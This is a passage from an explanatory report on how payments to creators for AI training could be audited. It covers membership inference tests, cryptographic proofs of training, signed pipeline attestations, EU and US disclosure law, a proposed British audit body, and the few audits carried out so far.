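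Training on a collection is much easier to detect than training on a single work. With 13 pairs of documents, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on the collection 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. An auditor who had only an earlier public version of the model would need 87 pairs. A newspaper could prepare for such a test by keeping some finished articles unpublished, and a law could require developers to give auditors an earlier version of each model. A novelist with one book cannot hold work back in this way, but the test did detect most individual papers once the model had trained on them somewhere between four and eight times.

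A developer can also weaken membership tests by paraphrasing texts before training on them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the tests are not sufficient evidence on their own in copyright disputes.

#### Proving how the training went

With cryptography, an audit could in principle rely on proof instead of investigation. The developer would first commit to its data by publishing a short code calculated from it. If anyone later changed the data, the code would no longer match. The developer would then prove that it trained the model on exactly that data.

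Proving training this way is still far too slow. Xia and colleagues report that, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month of training would take more than 80 years on the same hardware.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a proof about the finished model instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof doesn't establish what the model was trained on. It could give an auditor correct scores for a membership test without revealing the model, but it wouldn't make the test any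 better at detecting single works.

Other methods provide less certainty but need fewer resources. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that checks a random sample of the training and can also provide evidence that a developer did not use certain data. Secure hardware is faster than cryptographic proof but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* says that running full-scale training entirely inside it is often impractical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which inspectors compare logs from a sample of chips with a record of the training, and says the scheme still needs research.

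The cheapest option is a signed record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes one in which the developer signs a statement of the datasets, code and settings it used, tied to the exact model file it releases. This stops the developer from changing the statement later, but the statement may have been false when it was signed.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that would suit a fee per work particularly well. The developer commits to its data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later request any calculation on them, which could include a count of one society's works, without seeing the rest.

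Even a perfect proof would cover only the data that the developer committed to. If another model wrote some of that data, the proof wouldn't show which novels that model had learned from, so the synthetic-text loophole would remain.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has covered new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The summary describes the training data as a whole and needn't name individual works. It could help an auditor spot a missing category of data, but a novelist couldn't learn from it whether her book was used. The EU's code of practice for these providers doesn't require an independent audit.

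The European Parliament's resolution of March 2026 went much further, asking for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. According to Wolters Kluwer, providers that did not fully comply would be presumed to have infringed copyright, but could rebut that presumption. The French legal report's presumption that a work was used would be enough for a per-work fee, because the developer owes the fee whether or not the use was unlawful.

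Either presumption would give developers a reason to want an audit. At present an author has to prove use with evidence that the developer holds. If courts presumed use, the developer would need good records to avoid paying for books it never used, and methods that can show that data was not used would become worth paying for.

American law offers creators little more. California requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training datasets. A pending federal bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners demand records that identify their works, but many authors couldn't make that demand because they have transferred their copyright to a publisher.

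Kochetkov examined 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026, mostly from the EU, the United States and Britain. None creates a general duty for developers to acknowledge to authors that their work was used in training, and none requires developers to disclose any measure of a work's influence. One researcher selected and classified the documents, so such a duty may exist elsewhere. But in the jurisdictions where most of the proposals come from, the auditor of a scheme that paid by influence would apparently need a new law or a contract to get access.

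### Who would do the audit

*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine, 2026), a University of Southampton position paper, proposes a separate audit body for Britain. Developers would pay a levy when they carried out a major training run and again when they sold large volumes of output. A trust would distribute the money to creators, and the audit body would be independent of the trust so that the trust wouldn't be checking the figures behind its own payments.

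Developers would report their data in broad categories, such as licensed datasets, web pages and openly licensed material. The auditor would check whether those reports fit the available evidence and whether each developer's internal controls were sound, then publish its findings. It wouldn't try to work out how much each song contributed. Companies that refused to comply could face fines and restrictions on selling in Britain.

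This is much more feasible than an audit of influence, and it could probably catch a developer that left out a whole category of data. But it wouldn't help much with dividing the money. If the trust wanted to pay individual composers, it couldn't identify them from a report that a model had trained on 40,000 hours of British music.

The bill could also cause disputes, because the levy applies only to works that the developer hasn't licensed directly. A developer could save money by exaggerating how much of its data it had licensed, so the auditor would need to see the contracts. Javanshir and colleagues expect companies to exploit the rules and recommend penalties for misleading reports.

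### The audits so far

No AI payment scheme appears to have published an independent audit of its payments. The closest thing from within the industry is a test by the South Korean company Neutune of its own music generator, MixAudio, which creates music only from recordings it receives as input and logs each one. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced one input at a time and found that the output changed as expected. For example, a new reference recording changed the timbre but not the harmony. They also searched for copies of training tracks that weren't in the log, had listeners judge the closest matches, and found very few copies.

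That is useful evidence that the log is meaningful, but almost all the researchers work for Neutune, and they didn't check any royalties. The log also doesn't cover what the model learned from its training data without copying it.

France's competition authority had an independent trustee monitor a related kind of payment, which Google had committed to negotiate with news publishers. Kochetkov quotes the trustee's finding that Google never explained its offers in a way that would let publishers understand the formula behind them. The authority ruled that if the trustee can't verify a commitment, Google has failed to comply with it. A similar rule for AI payments would give developers a strong reason to keep records that an auditor can check.
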